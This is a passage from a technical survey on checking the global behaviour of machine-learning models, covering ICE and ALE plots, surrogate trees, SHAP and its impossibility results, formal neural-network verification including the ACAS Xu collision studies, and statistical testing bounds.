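at every value of x₁. ALE gives the same answer. Across an interval of width *w*, the output rises by *w* in half of the cases and falls by *w* in the other half, so the average change is zero. Both curves are flat, and a reader would conclude that x₁ does not matter. But moving x₁ from 1 to 2 changes the output by 1 in every single case.

The hospital's check would miss a milder version of this. Suppose that as the breathing rate goes from 28 to 40, the score rises by 10 points for 95 percent of patients and falls by 20 points for the rest. The average curve then rises by 8.5 points, although the shape claim is false for 5 percent of patients.

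Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing all the individual curves in one plot, which they called an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot. For f = x₁·x₂, half of the curves rise and half fall. The average of the curves is a useful summary only if they all follow a similar pattern, as *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) explains. For a claim about shape, such as that the output never falls as the input rises, the individual curves are much better evidence than the average, because one falling curve refutes the claim and the evaluator knows which patient it belongs to. A computer can check each curve in turn and find a falling one that nobody could spot by eye among 14,000 others. If no curve falls, the claim holds for the patients in the dataset over the values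 tried, but a new patient's curve might still fall.

Apley works through f = x₁·x₂ when both inputs follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. The partial dependence of x₁ is still zero everywhere, but its ALE curve is now the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley considers it largely academic which curve is right, since nobody should read single-input curves on their own when inputs interact this strongly.

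Both methods can also plot pairs of inputs, and a pair plot does reveal x₁·x₂. But the same cancellation can hide an interaction among three inputs. If the model's output is x₁·x₂·x₃, the inputs are independent, x₁ averages zero, and x₃, like x₂, is +1 or −1 equally often, then every single-input plot and every pair plot is flat. A model with 46 inputs has 15,180 triples, and no hospital will inspect that many plots. The ICE curves for x₁ would still fan out, so an evaluator would know that x₁ interacts with other inputs, but not which ones.

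### Surrogate models

One way to find which input interacts with another is to fit a readable model to the complex one. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) demonstrates this on simulated data with a known interaction. The average curve for one input diverged from the individual curves, and a decision tree trained to imitate the model identified the second input that caused the divergence.

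To build such a surrogate, an evaluator runs the complex model on a large set of cases and records its outputs. The evaluator then trains a small tree to predict those outputs, *not* the true outcomes, and limits its depth so that people can read it. The last step measures fidelity on fresh cases. For a yes-or-no decision, fidelity is usually the share of cases in which the tree *T* and the complex model *f* agree:

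fidelity = (number of cases with T(x) = f(x)) / n.

(Engineers also use "surrogate" for a fast stand-in for a slow simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, point out that such a stand-in is often as opaque as the simulation it replaces.)

Suppose that a tree agrees with the pneumonia network on 98 percent of 10,000 fresh cases and disagrees on the other 200. Suppose also that the network makes 20 dangerous errors on these cases, sending home patients who then die. All 20 could realistically be among the 200 disagreements, although fewer than one would be expected there if errors and disagreements were unrelated. A small tree achieves high fidelity by following common patterns, while a model's strangest behaviour may concern only a few patients. A branch that captured all 20 errors would raise fidelity by only 0.2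 percentage points, so the training algorithm will usually use its few branches elsewhere. Someone reading the tree would then see a sensible admissions policy with no sign of the dangerous errors.

A tree can also have high fidelity simply because the network makes one decision far more often than the other. If the network sends 95 percent of patients home, a tree that sends everyone home has a fidelity of 95 percent, although it differs from the network on every patient the network would admit. At a minimum, an evaluator should report fidelity separately for each decision.

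Even when a surrogate agrees with the model, it may rely on different inputs, as Rudin's example of a rule based on race showed. Two groups of researchers have shown that people could exploit this. Lakkaraju and Bastani took a model that relied on inputs its users would have rejected, such as race, and built high-fidelity explanations that mentioned only acceptable inputs correlated with them. People who saw these explanations became more willing to trust the model. Many readable models may imitate an unfair model about equally well, and Aïvodji and colleagues automated the search for ones that look fair.

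A hospital should therefore give little weight to a surrogate supplied by a model's seller. If the hospital can run the model itself, it can better test for direct reliance on race by changing only that entry in each record and checking whether the score changes. A surrogate can suggest what to test, but it is poor evidence for a mechanism claim, and it cannot establish a universal claim unless it agrees with the model everywhere.

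### Shapley values

Another approach tries to combine explanations of single predictions. The usual starting point is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes it as by far the most widely used explanation method in science. SHAP uses Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a game fairly among the players. The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

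For a set *S* of inputs, let v(S) be the average prediction when the inputs in *S* keep this patient's values and the other inputs take values from the data at large. The contribution of input *j*, out of *d* inputs, is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S with j) − v(S)),

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *j*. This is the average change in the prediction when *j* joins the fixed inputs, over all the orders in which the inputs could join.

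In the earlier example f = x₁·x₂, suppose x₁ averages zero and x₂ is equally often +1 and −1. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = +1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so there are two points to divide between the inputs. If the computer fixes x₁ first, the average prediction stays at 0, because x₂ still averages zero. Fixing x₂ then raises it to 2, so x₂ gets both points. In the other order, x₁ gets both. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets one point. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, the same calculation gives each input −1.

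A model with 46 inputs has about 70 trillion possible sets of inputs, too many to evaluate one by one. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), KernelSHAP works for any model but gives exact Shapley values only in the limit of infinitely many samples, while TreeSHAP calculates them exactly for models made of trees.

The definition of v(S) also involves a choice between two versions. The *interventional* version, given above, draws the missing inputs independently of the fixed ones. The *observational* version draws them from patients who match on the fixed inputs. Suppose a record gives a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the model reads only the Celsius entry. The interventional version assigns the whole contribution to Celsius, while the observational version divides it equally between the two entries because the Celsius value can be worked out from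 the Fahrenheit one. The interventional version is right for a mechanism claim about what the model reads, but it requires running the model on records with two contradictory temperatures. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that these two kinds of importance measure often disagree drastically when inputs are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings.

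### Adding attributions up

Analysts usually calculate a global score for an input by averaging the absolute values of its contributions over many cases. This solves the problem of the flat curve. In the example, x₁ contributes half of x₁·x₂ in each case, so its positive and negative contributions cancel in a plain average but not in an average of absolute values. The score shows that x₁ matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the output in a given case.

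Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used exact attributions for tree models to describe the models' overall behaviour in several ways. Plotting the contributions for every person, instead of only the average, revealed risk factors for death that were rare in the US population but had large effects. An average would hide these, because an input that moves the score by 50 points for one patient in 1,000 averages 0.05 points, so it ranks below one that moves everyone's score by 0.1 points. They also tracked attributions over time for a hospital model and could see which inputs were making its performance worse. The plots can only show effects that occur among the people in the data, so they would have missed a risk factor that the model handles badly in patients the hospital has not yet treated.

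Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that an average of zero does not mean a model ignores an input. They constructed a function of two inputs, with all the data lying on a ring. The first input's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, yet the function depends on that input. This can happen because SHAP combines input values from different cases, and most of these combinations lie off the ring, where the function's outputs can be chosen to cancel the contributions from points on the ring.

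They also found a simple repair, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values, so that ages, temperatures and test results from different patients are mixed at random. They proved that if the average size of an input's contribution is then small, removing the input would change the model's outputs very little. This holds even for KernelSHAP, however badly it approximates the exact values. The hospital could use the method to check whether the pneumonia score relies on a blood test being missing. The test is conservative, since an input may look important only because of the impossible patients that shuffling creates.

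Analysts also use these averages to rank inputs, but correlation causes a different problem here. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate models may each rely on a different one. A ranking faithful to each model would then put a different input first for each, whereas a stable ranking would be the same for both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it never leaves two inputs unranked) when models can differ in this way. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many models. This suits a scientist studying a disease, but a hospital that runs one model needs the ranking for that model and can give up stability. That ranking may not carry over to a retrained version of the model. For example, the four health systems that tuned the Epic Sepsis Model on their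 own patients could each have had a different ranking.

Explanations for images have to be combined in another way, because the same pixel shows different things in different images, so averaging its contributions would not be meaningful. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) made a heat map for each image, showing which areas contributed most to the classification, and used a computer to group similar heat maps. Each group suggests a strategy that the model uses. For a model that recognised horses, one group of heat maps highlighted a corner of the picture, where many of the horse photographs had a photographer's copyright tag. The researchers confirmed that the model was using the tag by pasting it onto a picture of a car, which the model then classified as a horse.

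This is probably the best-known case of local explanations leading to a global discovery. The model's reliance on the tag had not shown up in its accuracy on test images from the same collection. The discovery was easier because the tag was common enough to form a group, stayed in roughly the same place, and was obviously unrelated to horses once a person looked there. A faint colour cast over the whole picture would not have produced a bright corner, and a cue in three images out of thousands would not have formed a group.

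Network engineers have the same problem with models that identify which application produced a stream of internet traffic. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used dataset covering 15 applications, including Skype and Netflix. They looked only at each connection's port numbers and protocol, which are recorded in the packet headers. On average, 87 percent of an application's combinations of ports and protocol occurred in no other application, so a model could score highly by memorising port numbers. Many studies' tests would not reveal this, because they split the data at random by packet, which puts packets from the same connection in both the training set and the test set. Cherepanov and colleagues propose that experts review explanations, combined over groups of cases, and judge whether the model's cues make sense. What this method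 can find depends on which groups the expert examines and what the expert recognises.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version in PNAS, 2024) proves a limit that applies to SHAP and many of its alternatives. The limit covers any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is *linear* if the contributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the contributions for each model.

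The theorem concerns someone who sees an attribution for one input and has to infer from it how the model behaves near that input, for example whether raising the breathing rate would raise or lower the score. For any rule they use to do this, there are models on which the rule does no better than random guessing.

A model with one input shows why. Let the input *x* be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare two models:

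- Model A returns *x*.
- Model B returns 0.25 when *x* is at most 0.5, and 1.5 − *x* when it is higher.

Both models return 0.75 at *x* = 0.75 and average 0.5 over all cases, so any complete method must give *x* a contribution of +0.25 in both. But if *x* rises to 0.85, A's output rises to 0.85 and B's falls to 0.65. Someone who sees only the +0.25 can't tell which model it came from, and so can't predict which way the output will move.

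The theorem assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain functions like B, which slope the "wrong" way near the input and make up for it elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. If the evaluator knew that the model was a straight line, the +0.25 would show that it slopes upward, since an above-average *x* with a positive contribution implies an upward slope. The theorem also assumes that the question concerns a neighbourhood small enough to leave some of the data outside it, because functions like B need those data to make up for their slope near the input.

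Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to two practical tasks, detecting inputs that a model should not rely on and advising people how to change a decision. They recommend stating the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example, one extra run at 0.85 distinguishes A from B. This advice is sound, and it also applies to the hospital's claim about shape, because plotting individual curves tests that claim directly, while an attribution would only suggest an answer.

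The mistake that the theorem exposes still appears in proposals for regulated industries. Vadrevu (2026), in *SHARC*, recommends SHAP to banks that must justify their capital reserves to supervisors, arguing that its mathematical properties match what auditors need. One of these properties is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input's marginal contribution increases, the input's SHAP value cannot fall. Vadrevu takes this to mean that a larger shock cannot produce a smaller contribution to capital. But consistency compares two models on the same input, not two inputs to the same model. In model B, raising *x* from 0.75 to 0.85 lowers *x*'s contribution from 0.25 to 0.15, even though SHAP is working as defined. Vadrevu also emphasises that SHAP leaves no part of the capital figure unexplained, but this property, completeness, holds for both model A and model B.

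### Replies to the theorem

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading models exist, not that the models people train are usually misleading. Someone debugging a model may still reasonably use SHAP to decide where to look first. Verification is more demanding, because the evaluator has to rule out that the model is one of the misleading ones.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an evaluator must already know for an explanation to help. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the evaluator knows a limit on the depth. The slope of a smooth function at one point is uninformative unless the evaluator knows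 a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

The proof for trees uses the fact that a patient's SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for records that share at least one exact value with the patient. A deep enough tree can put any finite number of other patients in their own tiny compartments and return any output there without affecting the first patient's SHAP values. The result holds even for additive models, if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged. SHAP then gives the exact height of each curve at this patient's value, but no information about the rest of the curve.

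Knowing a limit on a tree's depth may not help much in practice. The model that Apley fitted to the census data was a sum of 6,000 small trees, each up to three levels deep. Written as a single tree, it could have up to 18,000 levels, and a tree within that limit can still behave in almost any way.

Some explanations are informative without any such limit. One is a rule that every patient in a given range gets the same decision, if the rule has no exceptions. Another is the nearest input that would get a different decision, if it really is the nearest, because every closer input must then get the same decision as the patient. Ordinary software finds such rules and inputs by trial and error and cannot guarantee that a rule has no exceptions or that an input is the nearest, so an evaluator who wants that guarantee needs a proof.

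*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games (2026)* traces the negative results about Shapley values to linearity and proposes nonlinear attribution methods. The diagnosis is convincing. For a model with 46 inputs, SHAP reduces 70 trillion average predictions to 46 numbers, and a linear method that does this must give identical attributions to a vast range of different models. Dropping linearity can change which models receive the same attributions, which may help with a particular task. But 46 numbers, at any realistic precision, still cannot distinguish all the ways a network could behave.

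### Whether local cases now add up to a global account

These results are directly relevant to ML10, the challenge of getting from local cases to global properties. Ashmore and colleagues warned that until someone solved this challenge, explanations could not help engineers correct a model's errors globally.

Günther and colleagues prove that, at least in the settings above, combining many explanations fails when a single one does. If one SHAP explanation is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, so is any finite number of them, and the same holds for slopes. This is the most direct result so far on ML10, and it rules out a general method that assumes nothing about the model.

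This result limits only what an evaluator can conclude with certainty. Even a million test results can't establish with certainty what a model will do on the next patient, because a deep enough decision tree could match all of them and still give any output on the next one. Hospitals still learn a great deal from a million test results because they can treat the next patient as a random draw from the same population and accept conclusions that are highly probable rather than certain.

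Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, explain an image network's global behaviour in terms of the parts of an object, such as a bird's head, wing and beak, but offer no guarantees. For each image, a program searches for the smallest sets of regions that keep the network's score for the correct class above 90 percent of its original value when everything else is blurred. People label the parts in a small share of the images, and the program transfers these labels to the rest by matching similar regions. Each set of regions then becomes a short list of parts, such as "head, wing, beak". The program picks the list that applies to the most images, then the one that applies to the most of those remaining, and so on until it has covered them all.

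The result is short and uses words that people understand, so it meets much of ML09, the companion challenge about human insight. Rathore and Tadepalli also test it properly, by deriving the lists from 70 percent of the images and counting how many of the other 30 percent they cover. But the program labelled regions correctly only 84 percent of the time on average, so if its mistakes were independent, it would name all the parts in a three-region explanation correctly only about 60 percent of the time. More fundamentally, coverage does not measure how well the lists help a person predict the network's output. "Head, wing, beak" may be enough for the network to recognise a bee-eater, but the same list may be enough for an albatross, so a person who had memorised every list could not predict the output for a new photograph. Rathore and Tadepalli caution that their explanations are not surrogates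 for this reason.

There has therefore been some progress on ML10, but it is narrow. The shuffling method of Bhattacharjee and colleagues provably infers a global property from local explanations, but only that the model hardly uses a given input. No comparable method exists for the hospital's claim about breathing rate, or for most of the other claims a deployer would want to check. Günther and colleagues leave open whether a large number of explanations could exclude dangerous behaviour with high probability instead of certainty. If they could, that would be more useful to a hospital than another way of drawing the plots.

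## Proving properties over whole regions of inputs

Testing cannot prove that every patient with a high fever and very low blood pressure gets a pneumonia score high enough for admission. If a neural network computes the score, a *verifier*, a program that analyses the network's arithmetic, can sometimes prove it.

The verifier searches for a counterexample, here a patient in the stated region whom the network would send home. If it proves that none exists, the claim holds for every patient in the region. If it finds one, the hospital has a specific case to examine, although it may combine values that no real patient could have. The verifier may also run out of time, which leaves the claim undecided.

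### How a verifier works

Many networks consist of layers of ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results to get a total *a*, and outputs max(0, *a*). The sums are linear equations, and software can solve large systems of them quickly. The maximum is not linear, but it has two linear pieces. When *a* is positive, the unit is *active* and outputs *a*, and when *a* is negative, the unit is *inactive* and outputs 0.

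Take a network with one input *x*, two units and one output *y*:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. The verifier adds the constraints −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5 to the three equations and checks whether any *x* satisfies them all.

The simplest method is to try every combination of active and inactive units. If the first is active and the second inactive, *x* is at least 0 and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If the first is inactive and the second active, *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1. The other two combinations are possible only at *x* = 0, where *y* is 0. No combination gives a *y* above 1.5, so the claim is true. But every extra unit doubles the number of combinations, and a network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

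Bounding avoids much of this work. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, each unit outputs at most 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is too weak to prove the claim, so the verifier splits the problem on the first unit. In the half where *x* is at least 0, −*x* cannot be positive, so the second unit must output 0 and needs no split. The second unit needs no split in the other half either, which leaves two cases instead of four. If the region had been 0.2 to 1, the bounds would have determined how both units behave without any splits.

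A better bound makes even this split unnecessary. The bound of 2 is loose because it lets both units output 1 at once, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The verifier can instead draw a straight line above each unit's graph. Between −1 and 1, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The *x* cancels, and the claim follows without any splits. The strongest verifiers pass straight-line bounds like these through every layer and split only where the bounds are too loose, a strategy called *branch and bound*.

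*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses this two-unit network as its running example and describes its output as always identical to its input. The network computes the absolute value of *x*, so the description is wrong for every negative input.

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any problem in 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network and a claim about it. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no verifier can be fast on every network. This worst-case result does not show that any particular network is hard to verify, or that a verifier ever needs as many as 2ⁿ steps for *n* units.

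### Proofs about an aircraft system, and the collisions they missed

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers had stored the best advisory for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. For an early prototype, researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network based on its previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds.

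Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks and proved six of them on every network they tried. They proved a seventh, about distant and slow intruders, on 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Those 41 proofs took 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰, partly because splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

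Two properties turned out to be false. One required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the requirement itself was wrong. The other failure was a real disagreement with the original table, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

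The verifier ran out of time on the remaining property, which was that one network would never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. That property covered every distance, angle and speed that the network accepts. Most of the proved properties cover much smaller regions. For example, one is that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet a second or more. The aircraft would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees a second to help. Proving this property is useful, but it cannot show that the system prevents collisions.

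Finding out whether it does requires analysing the networks and the moving aircraft together. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, under assumptions that favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally after losing vertical separation.

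Their method worked backwards from every possible collision:

1. Divide the collisions into about 1.27 million small groups by position, speed and heading.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier situations to a grid and run the networks on them, to see which ones would have produced the advisory that led to the collision.
4. Repeat from those situations until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.

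If step 4 reaches the start of an encounter, the system with rounded inputs can collide. Bak and Tran then replayed each such encounter on the original networks, without rounding. They usually found a real collision in less than a minute.

In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

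Random simulation could easily have missed such cases. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. When the aircraft were losing vertical separation, a batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, so most batches contained none.

They proved that a version of the system with rounded inputs is safe in one restricted case, in which the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. The proof took 32 minutes and checks for collisions only once a second. It doesn't cover the original system, but that wouldn't matter if an engineer deployed the rounded version. At 964 feet a second, just below the proven range, an aircraft using the original system could collide.

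The earlier proofs were correct, but each one constrains only a single advisory from a single network. A collision depends on a sequence of advisories from several networks and on how the aircraft moves between advisories. Similarly, in the hospital, a proof that the score is high for every patient with a dangerous fever does not show that those patients get a bed, because that also depends on who reads the score and when.

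### Small neighbourhoods and whole domains

Most verification research concerns *local robustness*, the claim that no small change to one particular input alters the answer. The region is a small box around that input. For one ACAS Xu input that Katz and colleagues tested, the verifier took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 did not alter the answer, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. A larger box leaves more units undecided, so the verifier must split more often.

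Local robustness does not extend directly to the whole domain, because any classifier that gives more than one answer has inputs so close to a boundary that a tiny change alters the answer. Katz and colleagues therefore define global robustness as a limit on how much the output scores can change when the input changes slightly. To check it, the verifier needs two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input. This doubles the number of units, and they managed the check only on small networks.

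The hospital's claim about breathing rate has the same form. Both copies would receive the same 45 other values, but one would get a higher breathing rate, and the verifier would search for a case where that copy gives the lower score. Many verifiers can now read such claims. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field adopted a new standard format in 2026 that can describe several copies of a network at once.

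### What verifiers could attempt in 2026

The 2026 competition included 3,618 problems on 553 networks, each with a time limit. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its 18 problems included some in which only one pixel could change. The size of the region matters as much as the size of the network. The problems that covered a controller's entire range of situations used networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

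The competition also included two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with large language models. The team that proposed them had shrunk them to only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers to make verification easier.

Ladner and colleagues report local robustness results for networks trained to be easy to verify. One network classified 83.5 percent of 10,000 small photographs correctly. For 66.0 percent, the verifier also proved that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. When the permitted change was 8/255, a network trained for that larger change classified 57.2 percent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 percent. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one test photograph, so these rates do not guarantee correct answers on new photographs.

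The competition covered language in a limited form, through a benchmark called safeNLP. A language model converts a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units sorts the list into one of two classes. One dataset concerns whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical questions. To build each region, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted them into numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. A verifier can then try to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof does not cover the language model, and a rewording the designers did not generate may fall outside the box.

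Verifiers can contain mistakes. The competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes problems with known answers to catch faulty tools. These checks matter more now that AI can write verifiers. The coding agent Claude Code wrote the second-place tool over two months. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round at every step. A claim proved by a very small margin could therefore fail on the hardware.

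### Features that settle the answer

A verifier checks a claim that somebody has already written. The field of formal explanation tries to produce the statement as well. One such statement is a *sufficient set* of features. For one input, a set is sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the same answer, whatever the other features are. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set *S* globally sufficient if this holds for every input:

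f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for all inputs *x* and *z*.

The left side is the model's output when the features in *S* come from *x* and the rest come from *z*. In the earlier loan model, income and debt together are globally sufficient, but income alone is not.

Bassan and colleagues proved that the type of model determines whether the smallest global set is harder to find than the smallest set for a single input. In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

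| Model | Smallest set for one input | Smallest set for all inputs | Assumption behind the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | coNP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Fast | P ≠ NP |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | coNP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ, which is stronger than P ≠ NP |

If P ≠ NP, no fast method exists for any entry labelled "complete". Researchers believe the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder still, in that no program could solve it quickly even if it could call a perfect, instant verifier.

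For a linear model, a program can check whether a set of fixed features settles one applicant's decision by adding up their contributions and setting every other feature to the value that most favours the opposite decision. To check this for all applicants, it must find out whether any combination of values for the fixed features brings the total close enough to the threshold for the other features to change the decision. That is as hard as finding numbers in a long list that add up to a given total.

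For trees and networks, the global problem is easier because it has only one minimal set of features. A feature belongs in that set exactly when changing it alone would change the decision for some input. A program can therefore start with all the features, check them one at a time in any order, and drop each one if the rest are still sufficient. For the pneumonia network, this would take 46 calls to a verifier. But a single input can have exponentially many minimal sets of different sizes, and a program may have to search through them to find the smallest.

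The global set is usually too large to be informative. It includes every input that matters for even one unusual patient, so the set for the pneumonia network would probably contain all 46 inputs.

### Efficient explanations with weaker guarantees

*Unifying Formal Explanations* relaxes the requirement from certainty to probability. It uses the score from the loan example, the average chance that two applicants who match on the chosen features get the same decision. The paper proves that adding a feature can never lower this global score, but it can lower the score for a single applicant. For example, the loan model refuses an applicant with high income and high debt. Three quarters of all applicants are refused, but only half of those with high income are, so adding income lowers this applicant's score from 0.75 to 0.5. The global score rises from 0.625 with no features to 0.75 with income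 and 1 with both income and debt.

This makes the global problem easier to solve. A program can remove features one at a time until removing any single one would take the score below the target. Removing several features can never score better than removing one of them, so no smaller part of the remaining set can reach the target. For any model that runs quickly, including a neural network, this search takes polynomial time when the average is over a fixed dataset. The corresponding problem for one input has no polynomial-time solution for neural networks or tree ensembles unless P = NP.

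The fixed dataset is a serious limitation. If a test result is recorded so precisely that no two patients in the dataset share a value, each patient matches only themselves, and that one feature gets a perfect score of 1. Although the guarantee is correct for the dataset, it is useless for new patients.

Koriche and Bounia instead average over every combination of feature values, assuming the features are independent. Their algorithm runs the model on chosen inputs and, with high probability, returns a set of features whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best set of that size. On small networks with 8 to 20 yes-or-no features, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a method that adds the most useful feature at each step and can miss features that matter only in combination.

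These results are better than the theory guarantees. The tolerance was 0.35, which is very loose because even an empty set scores at least 0.5, and the runs used a hundredth of the samples the theory requires. With about 60 features, the algorithm takes several hours and its guarantee becomes trivial.

### Why a set of features is not a description

For a network trained on the COMPAS rearrest data, the best three features were whether a person is over 31, whether they are under 25, and whether they have more than two prior offences. Two people who match on all three get the same prediction about 86 percent of the time. This score does not show which prediction they get, because a network that made the opposite prediction for every person would have the same best three features and the same score.

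An analyst could add the missing information by listing the network's most common prediction for each of the eight combinations. The result would be a surrogate model, with the weaknesses of any surrogate. The score implies that it would agree with the network on between 86 and 93 percent of cases. The percentages also assume that the features are independent, which would make some people both over 31 and under 25.

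Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025) study global necessary reasons in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*. A *global necessary reason* is a condition that every input with a given answer must meet, such as "everyone who gets a loan has a high income". Checking this kind of universal claim on a ReLU network is coNP-complete. The claim also describes the network's behaviour only partially, because many people with high incomes may still be refused. A list of every combination that leads to approval would be exact, but Calautti and colleagues note that it can be exponentially long, so they keep their conditions simple and give up exactness.

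### Using an understanding of the network to shorten a proof

Ordinary verifiers do not use knowledge of what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, and wrote 102 proof strategies that each guarantee a minimum accuracy over all possible lists.

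There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers when each number can take 64 values. The longest proof runs the model on all of them. The shorter proofs rely on the fact that the model gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number with the most weight. If a proof shows from the parameters that a larger number always gets enough extra weight, one calculation covers many lists.

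Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but proofs that described the network's real mechanism more faithfully gave better guarantees. A plausible but wrong explanation will not support a strong guarantee, so researchers can use these proofs as a strict test of explanations of a network's *circuits*, the parts that carry out a particular computation.

The main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models was what the researchers call compounding structureless errors. An account of a mechanism leaves out many small irregularities in the parameters. These may mostly cancel in practice, but without an explanation for them, a proof must assume that they all push towards a wrong answer. These worst-case errors build up with each step of the computation until the guarantee is worthless.

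In a follow-up, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a ReLU layer in a transformer that adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division. They found that the layer's output approximates an integral, which let them bound it without checking every input. Both this task and the earlier one have an exact definition of the right answer for every input. A similar proof for a general-purpose language model would first require such a definition for ordinary text.

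## Inferring overall behaviour from tests

Tests can strongly support a claim about a rate, such as the hospital's limit of 1 death per 100 patients sent home on the basis of their pneumonia score. If 50 of 10,000 such patients die, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.63 percent. Tests are much less useful for verifying that something almost never happens.

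### What a run of clean tests shows

Let *p* be the chance that a model fails on any one use. If *n* tests are independent, the chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

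p ≈ 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, an evaluator who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. A model that failed at that rate and was used a million times a day would fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the evaluator would need 3 million clean tests.

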